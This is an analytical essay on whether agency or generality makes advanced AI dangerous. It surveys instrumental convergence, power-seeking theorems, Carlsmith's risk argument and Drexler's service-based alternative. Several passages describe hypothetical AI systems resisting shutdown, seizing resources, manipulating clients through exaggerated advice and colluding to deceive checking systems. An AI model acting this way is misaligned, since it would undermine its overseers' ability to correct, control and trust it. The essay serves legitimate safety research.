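# Agent versus service or general versus specialist: which distinction captures the risk from advanced AI

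## Two ways of dividing AI systems

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly rely on two distinctions to identify which capable systems could cause a catastrophe. One separates agents, which pursue goals by acting, from services, which return a bounded result for a given task. The other separates general systems, competent across many domains, from specialists, competent in one or a few. The two distinctions divide systems differently. For example, a self-driving car is a specialist that acts, while a chatbot with no access to the internet or other software is a general system that only replies.

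The choice between the two distinctions matters because each implies a different remedy. If agency makes a system dangerous, developers can avoid most of the danger by building services, however much those services know. If generality does, developers should build specialists, and it matters less whether the specialists act on their own. The remedies also have different drawbacks. Relying on services means that people have to carry out the system's proposals themselves. Developers who build only specialists need a separate system for each kind of work, and they lose whatever a system gains by applying skills from one field to another.

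Recent proposals often combine the two distinctions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) favours "tool AI" (specialised systems that people use to solve specific problems) over "agentic AI" (autonomous systems that make decisions on people's behalf). This contrast varies both specialisation and autonomy, so it leaves out specialised systems that make decisions and general systems that do not. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a 2025 statement of the company's aims, also describes problem-oriented systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and lack high degrees of autonomy. Such systems may well be safe, but the description leaves open whether their narrowness, their lack of autonomy, or only the combination would make them so.

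In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a nonprofit that worked on AI risk for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent, when it could work like Google Maps and show its user options. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued at length that an agent far more capable than people, pursuing almost any goal, might resist correction and take control of resources. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, replied that AI was developing as a range of services "in which agency is optional". Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, doubted that systems built task by task would become that capable, and focused on systems that generalise. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, returned to the worry about agents and proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates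 probabilities without pursuing goals.

### Agents, services, tools and oracles

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some state of the world, and adjusts them as the world responds. Computer scientists have never settled on one definition, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that consistently serve goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Arguments about catastrophe need something close to the 2023 definition, because the textbook's covers so much ordinary machinery that the distinction between agents and services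 would do little to separate one system from another.

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as running code, spending money or moving a machine. Intelligence covers acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes and selecting behaviour to reach them. They count a system as goal-directed if, all else being equal, it favours one outcome in its environment over another. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning. A classifier is not if it has only learned the probability of each label, but it is if it artificially gives one label double weight.

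They hold that a system needs all three parts before it can pose the danger of escaping human control, so removing any one should prevent most such cases. In this scheme, specialisation is a way of limiting intelligence. A specialist that acts is then a weaker agent rather than a different kind of system, which is one reason the two distinctions are hard to separate.

A service, in Drexler's sense, delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation, image recognition and internet search are typical examples. A service can also act in the world. Drexler counts the planning and perception inside a self-driving car as services to the rest of the car, and treats agents as one class of product that provides services. A program that books a flight acts but still fits the definition, because its work ends when the ticket arrives. A system with an open-ended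 goal and no point at which it has finished does not. The contrast between agent and service is therefore partly about whether a system acts and partly about how open-ended its goal is, and writers who use these terms do not always mean the same one.

A tool computes and displays options and leaves a person to act. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs that can be identical except for the last step. Both first calculate, from an existing data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. The agent then executes A, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well. Google Maps, for example, works as a tool when it scores routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

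An oracle is a system that only answers questions. Karnofsky wanted to distinguish tools from oracles because the oracles he had read about were themselves agents with a driving objective of their own. People either confined these agents in a "box" or designed the objective so that they would answer helpfully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, still classified Karnofsky's proposal under "planning Oracles" in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. A route planner fits the plain definitions of both a tool and an oracle. The two men disagreed about what would produce the answers inside a much more capable system, and a user who sees only the answers may be unable to tell.

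### Three senses of "general"

A general system with human-level ability is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as at least median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as outperforming groups of thousands of human experts who work together for years. Both definitions concern breadth and skill, not goals. Breadth can mean at least three things.

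Generality can mean the range of tasks a system offers. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, lean towards this sense, calling a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. They find the alternatives worse. Counting use cases is difficult because a use case has no natural size. When a language model translates messages on a social media site, the use could be "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text), and the system looks less general with each answer. They also consider a standard based on revenue, which they attribute to a leaked document from OpenAI and Microsoft, but point out that it would make BlackRock's trading algorithm Aladdin much more general than any language model. Under their own definition, a recommendation system with trillions of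 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) is still a specialist if recommendations are all anyone can ask it for.

Breadth can also mean broad knowledge or the ability to pick up new tasks. Ngo is interested in the second. He separates systems that developers have optimised for each task from systems that can manage a new task with little or no task-specific training, because they generalise from earlier experience. His example of the latter is GPT-2, a 2019 language model that learned to predict the next word and then did well on other language tasks without further training for them. Ngo treats this distinction as a spectrum. A game-playing program that learns by playing against itself and later plays against humans has either repeated one task or generalised to a very similar one, depending on how one defines a task.

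Drexler's discussion of translation shows most clearly that a system can be general in one of these senses but not in another. Translation turns one text into another and then stops. Doing it superbly might take deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics, chemistry and engineering, since people write about all of these. Such a system would have very wide knowledge but perform only one task. An ordinary office suite is nearly the opposite. It can do a great many things, but engineers wrote each function separately, and it learns nothing new. Ngo imagines an agent that learns to follow instructions in a simulated world. It might adapt quickly to unfamiliar tasks while knowing little about the real world.

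"Build specialists" could therefore mean offering fewer tasks, teaching the system less, or training it so that its skills do not transfer. A company can offer fewer tasks by limiting what users can choose to do with a general model, but the model keeps its knowledge and its ability to learn. Drexler argues that training a translation system for both quality and efficiency would focus all its computation on translating, so that even vast knowledge need not lead to strategic behaviour. That claim is about the effects of training, and limiting the tasks on offer provides no evidence for it.

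### Five systems in four cells

Two training methods produced most of the systems in dispute. The first trains a language model, which is a large neural network, to predict how a text continues, using an immense body of human writing. In the second, reinforcement learning, a system acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the system to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is a reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Developers now commonly train a model on text first, then use reinforcement learning to make it follow instructions. Bengio and colleagues think the model is not goal-directed before the reinforcement learning but typically is afterwards. Scaffolding, ordinary software that feeds the model observations and carries out the actions it proposes, can then supply the affordances.

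Five sample systems make the distinctions concrete:

- A translation service takes in a text and returns it in another language. It may know a great deal, but it offers one task.
- A genome-design model has learned from DNA sequences and returns a new sequence to a user's specification.
- A trading algorithm watches a market, places orders and adjusts them as prices move, all in pursuit of profit.
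- A general question-answering model without tools replies on almost any subject. It cannot run code, search the web or send a message.
- A general agent that uses a computer takes an instruction and works through browsers, files and programs until it judges the job done.

| | Returns a result (service, tool or oracle) | Acts towards a goal (agent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialist** | Translation service; genome-design model | Trading algorithm |
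| **General** | Question-answering model without tools | Agent that uses a computer |

The translation service is in the top row because of what it offers. Someone who classified systems only by breadth of knowledge would put it in a lower row.

Real systems also combine autonomy and generality in different ways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems on scales that start at 0. Waymo's driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model rated with tools attached, also gets 3 for generality, but it scores one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, goal complexity and efficacy, meaning how much it can change its surroundings. The ratings are judgements, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones rated, but they still show that autonomy and generality can vary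 separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as one of the four constituents of agency, although they grant that not every definition of an agent includes it. If generality is part of agency, it no longer makes sense to ask which of the two is the dangerous property.

People who blame agency and people who blame generality agree that the computer-using agent is dangerous and the translation service is not. They disagree about the trading algorithm, a specialist agent that only the first group suspects, and the question-answering model, a general service that only the second group suspects. Someone who thinks that danger requires both properties would suspect neither. The genome-design model is a problem for all three views because each treats specialist services as safe, yet a person might try to use this one to design a pathogen.

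### Three routes to catastrophe

Whether that last case counts against a distinction depends on the kind of catastrophe considered. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) name three extreme outcomes: human extinction, an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. They insist that evidence of serious harm is not yet evidence of a complete path to any of these. They also separate the ways trouble could start, because different ones call for different safeguards.

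Loss of control is a catastrophe in which AI systems act against their operators' intent and nobody can stop or correct them. Most of the literature on agents concerns this risk. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose using an AI system, which may be working exactly as its designers intended. Bengio and colleagues state that their non-agentic design addresses only accidental loss of control. They write that a user could still exploit it to design a bioweapon, and that preventing this would take additional guardrails, security measures and law.

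The remaining route is accident or gradual structural harm, where nobody intends the damage and no system resists its operators. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish several forms of it. An organisation may deploy a system carelessly or under competitive pressure. Many institutions may come to depend on the same model and so fail at the same time. People may also hand over decisions one by one until they can no longer take them back, without any single incident marking the change. A distinction that works well for one route may be useless for another.

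### What a good dividing line has to do

A dividing line between dangerous and safe systems has to pass three tests. One is that it should sort systems with few errors. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn against both burdening systems that can do little harm and putting too few safeguards on those that can do a lot. A rule against all agents would cover the trading algorithm and the driverless car as well as the computer-using agent, and a rule against all general systems would cover a question-answering model that can only reply.

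The dividing line should also be hard for a system to cross. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that tools, memory or a new setting can change an agent's profile even when the underlying model stays the same. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn their non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and having other software carry out the answers. Specialists might similarly broaden into general systems. In each case it matters how much skill and money the change takes, and whether anyone else would notice it.

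Lastly, the distinction has to support a workable precaution. A developer, buyer or inspector must be able to tell which side a system is on. An inspector can list a system's affordances, since they consist largely of permissions and connections to other software. Goals are harder to inspect, and the number of tasks a system performs depends on how one counts, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues found with their translation example. Developers must also be willing to accept the precaution, or governments able to enforce it. Bengio and colleagues think that competition between companies and between countries is already selecting for more autonomous systems, and a precaution that asks developers to give up autonomy in their systems would have to work despite that pressure.

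## Why goals can lead to power-seeking, and in which systems

Fears about losing control of AI rest on the claim that a system pursuing a goal, whatever the goal is, will usually do better if it stays switched on and gains more resources. It might therefore resist its operators or compete with people for resources, even if nobody gave it a reason to dislike them. Philosophers call the underlying thesis instrumental convergence, which holds that many different final goals give an agent the same subgoals. If the thesis applied to every capable system, neither services nor specialists would be safe, but it comes with conditions that largely determine which systems it covers.

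### The chess robot and the five subgoals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument. He described several "drives", or tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example was a robot that plays chess. A robot that picks whichever actions lead to the most chess will act to stay on, because it can't play once someone turns it off. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that the robot would try to break into other machines, copy itself and take resources. To behave this way, the robot only has to predict what would reduce the amount of chess it plays, and it doesn't need to fear death or love power.

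*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divides the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill is useful for any goal, so a very intelligent system could in principle aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that any particular combination is easy to build.

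The instrumental convergence thesis then predicts how agents with very different goals would behave. Bostrom lists five subgoals that would help with most of them:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists in the future can do more for a goal that concerns the future.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent whose final goals change will stop working towards its present ones.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions.
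- Technological perfection: more efficient technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resource acquisition: matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

He makes exceptions to most of these. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need more intelligence of its own. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or that faces rivals as powerful as itself.

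Other conditions matter more for the choice between agents and services. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* also applies the thesis to "situated" agents, roughly those in an environment they can observe and affect. A system whose goal is complete once it has replied does not meet the condition about the future, however intelligent it is.

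### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a result related to Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal arguments. Their result applies to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of states and a set of actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

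Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, R(s) is the reward for the current state s, and V\*(s, γ) is the greatest total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards. E is the average over draws of R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, which the agent cannot influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, so that it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

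A small example shows how options create power. Suppose that an agent has two actions. One leads to a permanent end state in which the agent is off, and the other leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three more permanent end states. The agent maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the end states' rewards matter. If we draw those four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, each end state has the same chance of being the best, so the best lies beyond the junction in 3/4 of draws. An optimal agent goes to the junction in those cases and chooses the off state in the remaining 1/4.

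If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. So most reward functions favour the action that leads to more power.

The theorem does not need random draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the highest reward lies beyond the junction. Turner and colleagues use this kind of counting to define what holds for "most" reward functions. They prove that policies with the best long-run average reward tend to avoid ending up in any one state that they cannot leave. Researchers often model shutdown as such a state, so these policies tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, although most of them do not resemble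 the game's real scoring.

Suppose a service faces the same choice just after finishing a translation, and its score depends only on the text it has already returned. Nothing that happens next can change that score, so all four end states are worth the same and the service has no reason to prefer the junction in any draw. It therefore has no incentive to stay on, even though it may be as intelligent as the agent and has the same actions open to it.

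A system that looks exactly one step ahead, with γ = 0, falls between the two. It compares the reward for being off with the reward for standing at the junction. If both come from the same distribution, each is higher half the time, and the options beyond the junction make no difference. Turner and colleagues observe the same thing in one of their own examples. A service halfway through its translation has a reason to keep running, since a program that stops early returns nothing, but that reason ends when it delivers the text.

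The theorem assumes that the agent's policy is optimal and that the agent can observe a world with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, even when they outperform every human. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

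In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality and extended the result to a wide range of decision procedures that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as the reward function. As *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes explicit, the prediction holds for a trained system only insofar as the system optimises the reward it was trained on.

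### High intelligence with a bounded goal

Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence does not apply to every superintelligent system. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a superintelligent system can have the goal of completing one task of limited scope and duration. He grants that a modest goal can lead to an enormous subgoal. Around 1990, AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess might convert all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. But Google's neural translation system had no goal beyond translating a given sentence, and applying more intelligence to the sentence would not widen that goal. A system doing this kind of task would get no net benefit from preserving itself or gathering resources.

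Drexler expects something like the five subgoals to appear anyway in an economy of AI services, because people keep useful software running, protect it from tampering and pay for what it needs. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, because they arise from many local incentives without any system planning to gain power. He thinks it would be a mistake to treat the whole economy as one agent with a will.

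His argument shows that a highly intelligent system with a bounded goal is possible. But developers who set a bounded task may not reliably get such a system, partly because a goal can be small without being bounded. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value. Similarly, an agent that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to defend it.

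Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares formalised a similar idea in 2015. Their model divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. An agent that is indifferent to a region will strip it of resources whenever they would serve its goals better elsewhere. If the agent does care about the region, but could gain or lose at most c units of utility from changes there, it will still take the resources when they are worth more than c elsewhere. An agent that cares about only a small part of the world can therefore still harm the rest. Thorstad (2024), who describes the model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that designers choose how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live and could simply make that weight large.

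The paperclip agent keeps going because acquiring extra resources doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about. *Instrumental Divergence*, a paper by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, describes the opposite case, a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. That system has no use for advanced technology or hoarded resources, because acquiring them would delay the milk. Drexler's services resemble it because each has to finish without undue cost or delay. For Drexler's argument to hold, a bounded goal must limit the time and resources spent on it as well as the result.

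Training can also produce a goal that differs from the task. Thorstad distinguishes the function that training rewards from whatever a system learns to optimise internally, and notes that researchers disagree about whether systems will optimise anything internally. Suppose one translation system aims only to translate well, while another translates well as a means to some longer-term end. They might return identical texts and earn identical scores, and the developers could not then tell from the scores alone which system they had built.

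Drexler relies here on the pressure for efficiency, which he expects to remove off-task planning as well as off-task actions. This is plausible if planning takes up computation that the task needs and training penalises the waste. The pressure would be weaker on a large model with computation to spare. It also would not remove planning that the task itself requires. A system that has to run a company for a year must take account of its budget and of who could halt its work, even if its job ends on a fixed date. Drexler's translation system is a good example of a bounded service, but only experiments on trained systems, and not his discussion of orthogonality, can establish whether training would give the same result for long and varied work.

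### What a system has to know

A goal with wide scope is not enough to make a system seek power. An ordinary chess program chooses moves that lead to a win, but it represents only the board and the legal moves. It does not represent its off-switch, so it cannot compare a future in which it stays on with one in which it is turned off. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it can predict what will happen when someone reaches for the switch.

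The Pac-Man result has the same limit. An optimal player avoids the ghosts because death in the game is a state in the model, but it does not tend to stop someone from unplugging the console, because the model doesn't include that event.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds this requirement into his argument. He restricts it to systems that have three properties:

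- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining or keeping power over people and the environment would lead to.

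Carlsmith's rough test of strategic awareness is whether the system's models could answer, about as well as a human could, questions such as what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use those models when it plans. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as a planner but has no model of anything beyond the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars probably lack strategic awareness too. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request may contain a great deal of information about power, but it does not count as a planner unless it is using the plan to pursue an objective of its own.

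He does not require competence in every domain. He says that a system can be dangerous without reaching human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence, and that its advanced capability may come from many smaller systems working together. A system that only planned cyberattacks would ordinarily be called a specialist, but it could have all three properties if its plans took account of the people who might shut it down.

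Generality therefore matters to the argument mainly as breadth of knowledge. To seek power, a system needs to understand what power is and how people might take it away, but it does not have to perform many tasks or learn new ones quickly. In practice, these kinds of generality often occur together. A language model's training text covers computers, companies and off-switches, whereas the developers of a chess program would have to add such knowledge deliberately. Carlsmith also expects highly specialised systems to need less planning and strategic awareness, although he leaves open what several of them might do together.

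In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires more than systems with these three properties. People would also have to deploy such systems, some of the systems would have to seek power in unintended ways, and their efforts would have to disempower nearly all of humanity. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

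### Objections and replies

Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to do from what would be useful to it. Thorstad thinks this inference needs its own argument. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about how strong the desire for power is. A state that seeks power will not necessarily destroy every competitor, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

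Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. Designers choose a reward function deliberately, so the behaviour of most possible functions may be weak evidence about the one they choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that their theorem does not establish this difficulty, so they would have to argue for it.

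His "Dreamland" example shows that the result depends heavily on how the modeller divides the world into states. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which the agent can never leave and where it does something like counting sheep. In the junction example, nine such states would be enough to reverse the result. The best of the twelve end states would then lie in Dreamland in 3/4 of draws, so most reward functions would favour going there. If a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like being shut down, we can learn little about its behaviour by counting states. If it would prefer Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make it harmless.

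This is a strong objection to treating the 3/4 as a forecast. The example still shows why an agent with goals about the future can have a reason to remain switched on, but how often trained systems have such goals depends on how people design and train them.

Gallow examines the thesis with decision theory, imagining an ideally rational agent whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. In more complicated decisions, Gallow finds that it tends to choose options that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose options that allow more choices later. It has no general tendency to seek survival, intelligence, technology or resources.

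The preference for more choices, which explains the junction example, can conflict with survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. Playing opens up more possible choices, so Gallow's agent is more likely to play, all else being equal.

A reader of Gallow's draft objected that its models include no action like gaining resources, which increases an agent's control over everything it does later. The reader imagined a world with a million time steps in which technology and resources magnify later actions, and expected most random goals to favour acquiring them early. Gallow replied that seeking power in such a world would make more plans available but also leave more to chance, and did not know which effect would be stronger. The argument that agents will seek resources therefore depends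 heavily on the environment and on the agents' actual goals.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the premises of the case for catastrophe rely on different senses of intelligence. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control relies on general intelligence, which should include the ability to reflect on one's own goals, while the orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given end. A system with general intelligence might reconsider an absurd goal, and one with only instrumental intelligence might be unable to outwit humanity. Thorstad, who calls this the "wise fool problem", adds that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements.

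Bostrom's paper contains a partial reply. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, a system could plan very well and still lack whatever would make those facts motivate it. Carlsmith's version also doesn't rely on a single notion of intelligence, since it lists the abilities an agent would need. A system could excel at science, hacking and persuasion without being disposed to revise its final goals, and it could know that people would condemn an action without caring that they would.

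The objection does show that we shouldn't assume a broad system will be indifferent to moral reasons. If wider understanding makes a system more responsive to them, a general agent could be less dangerous than a narrow planner with no grasp of ethics.

More recent criticism concerns goal preservation, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. It requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, and an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it breaks no requirement. This may well be right about rationality, but it matters less for predicting what a system will do. A system that ranks plans by their expected results will give a low rank to a plan in which it abandons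 its goal halfway, whether or not the change would be irrational.

Bostrom's argument depends on the notion of "promoting" a goal. One account defines promotion in terms of probability, and another in terms of fit. Sharadin (2024) argues that accepting either account weakens the argument's alarming conclusions.

### Which systems meet the conditions

The argument for power-seeking requires wide goal scope together with a model of the world that covers power. Wide scope here means that later events, and the use of further resources, can still affect how well the system achieves its goal. The five sample systems meet these conditions to different degrees:

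| System | Does its goal have wide scope? | Does its model of the world cover power? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation service | No, its task ends with the text | Possibly, if it has learned from broad enough writing |
| Genome-design model | No, its task ends with the sequence | No, it has learned from DNA |
| Trading algorithm | Yes, if it pursues profit indefinitely | No, if it models only the market |
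| Question-answering model without tools | Depends on what training produced | Yes, in large part |
| Agent that uses a computer | Depends on the instruction and on training | Yes, in large part |

Neither agency nor generality alone is enough to identify the systems that might seek power. The trading algorithm is an agent with an open-ended goal, but its model of the world leaves out its off-switch, so it cannot plan around it. The question-answering model may understand off-switches well but have no goal that would give it a reason to stop people from using its own. Carlsmith would still count it as a potential agent, because a system that can only answer questions can still plan when choosing its answers. To become a candidate for power-seeking, the trading algorithm would need a broader model of the world, and the question-answering model would need a lasting goal.

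## Services with bounded tasks as an alternative to agents

If a system will seek power only when it has both a goal of wide scope and an understanding of power, one precaution is never to give any system such a goal. Drexler argues that people would give up very little by taking this precaution. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a growing collection of services could eventually do any task a person can do, including building more services. The collection would be general without any part of it having to be a general agent.

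### How a collection of services becomes general

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers mostly imagined this as a single agent that rewrites itself. Drexler starts instead from the way people do AI research and development (R&D). The work consists of tasks such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. These tasks are loosely connected, and none of them takes universal competence. His argument has three steps:

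- Advances in AI let people automate or speed up human tasks, one after another.
- The parts of AI R&D that people still do themselves are human tasks.
- Advances in AI will therefore automate or speed up more and more of AI R&D.

Progress in AI can speed up further progress without any system modifying itself. By 2017 researchers were using reinforcement learning to find better network architectures and training rules, although people still had to decide what the search should cover.

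Development itself then becomes a set of services. When a client asks for a new application, one service interprets the request, others suggest ways to build it, and still others write, test, monitor and upgrade the result. Suppose a hospital wants software to plan its rosters and none exists. The development services could produce a roster planner that does nothing else. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. The development services jointly have that ability, but the roster planner does not, and the development services do not run the hospital.

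This arrangement depends on separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but software developers routinely separate them. A self-driving car can run on fixed software while a central service learns from the millions of miles the fleet drives and issues an upgrade. The product stays the same between upgrades, so developers can test each version before releasing it. The ability to pick up new tasks, which is what Ngo means by generality, would belong to the development process rather than the products.

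Translation is Drexler's main example of such a product. Google trained a translation system on 12 language pairs, using no more parameters than its model for a single pair (278 million), and the system did nearly as well as the best single-pair models. It encoded sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever their language, which suggests that it had begun to represent meaning. But it still only turned one string of text into another. The training data, the scoring and the limits on computation defined the task, so nobody had to write a formal definition of translation to keep the system within it.

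Drexler leaves open how many other tasks fit this pattern, and some clearly do not. He imagines a reinforcement learning system with full internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that share prices will fall and then crash a power grid to make them fall.

### Honest advice and collusion

A service that only gives advice still changes the world through the people who follow it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to a client who carries it out, and the client has a 50% chance of accepting an honest description. An adviser that maximises results can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5 from honesty. If exaggeration raises the chance of acceptance to 90%, the adviser can expect 9, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Drexler proposes scoring advice by the value of the outcome if the client accepts. That value is 10 in both cases, so the adviser gains nothing by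 manipulating the client. He concedes that competition between developers may still favour advice that appeals to people over advice that helps them.

People could also have AI systems check one another's answers, but this fails if the systems collude. Drexler assumes the worst about the individual systems, treating each as superintelligent and possibly deceptive, and asks which circumstances would let them deceive people together:

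| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A scheme that survives some defectors | A scheme that fails unless every system joins |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions, most of them unobservable |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | No common knowledge of much that matters |

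He thinks engineers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions in the right-hand column. Different systems can propose competing answers and different critics can look for flaws, so one honest critic is enough to expose a deception. Each system can start every problem with no memory of earlier ones and receive only the information it needs. In this arrangement, adding more untrustworthy components can make the whole system safer.

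The argument relies heavily on the systems being different from one another. Preventing them from communicating may not be an adequate substitute for those differences, since even pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

Drexler sees risks in services too. He expects them to help people build dangerous agents, empower people with bad intentions and make addictive products easier to create. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to online debates on AI safety, added that harmful services may arrive first, because many services that reduce risk seem to need broad reasoning, whereas many that increase it need only solve technical problems. If so, a world of specialists could be most dangerous early on.

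### Ngo's objections

Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) followed several months of conversations with Drexler. Ngo accepted that services might replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought that later on, powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. Drexler's report discusses most of the same issues, though not as a direct reply to Ngo. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written a summary of the report, also answered Ngo in an online discussion.

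**Many tasks may not split into separable parts.** While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay. He accepted the idea of modules but objected to requiring that people specify or at least understand them, because systems that learn their own internal structure already outperformed systems with hand-designed parts. Without that requirement, he pointed out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service.

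Drexler's best counterexample is engineering design. One component discusses the request with the client, a second turns the resulting concept into technical specifications, and a third generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. A shared library stores useful results. Human engineers organise their work in much the same way. Drexler adds that a single agent would have to perform all these functions too, and that hiding them inside a black box would not make them simpler. But engineers have spent generations developing specifications that let them divide the work, and nobody has developed similar specifications for understanding an unfamiliar idea.

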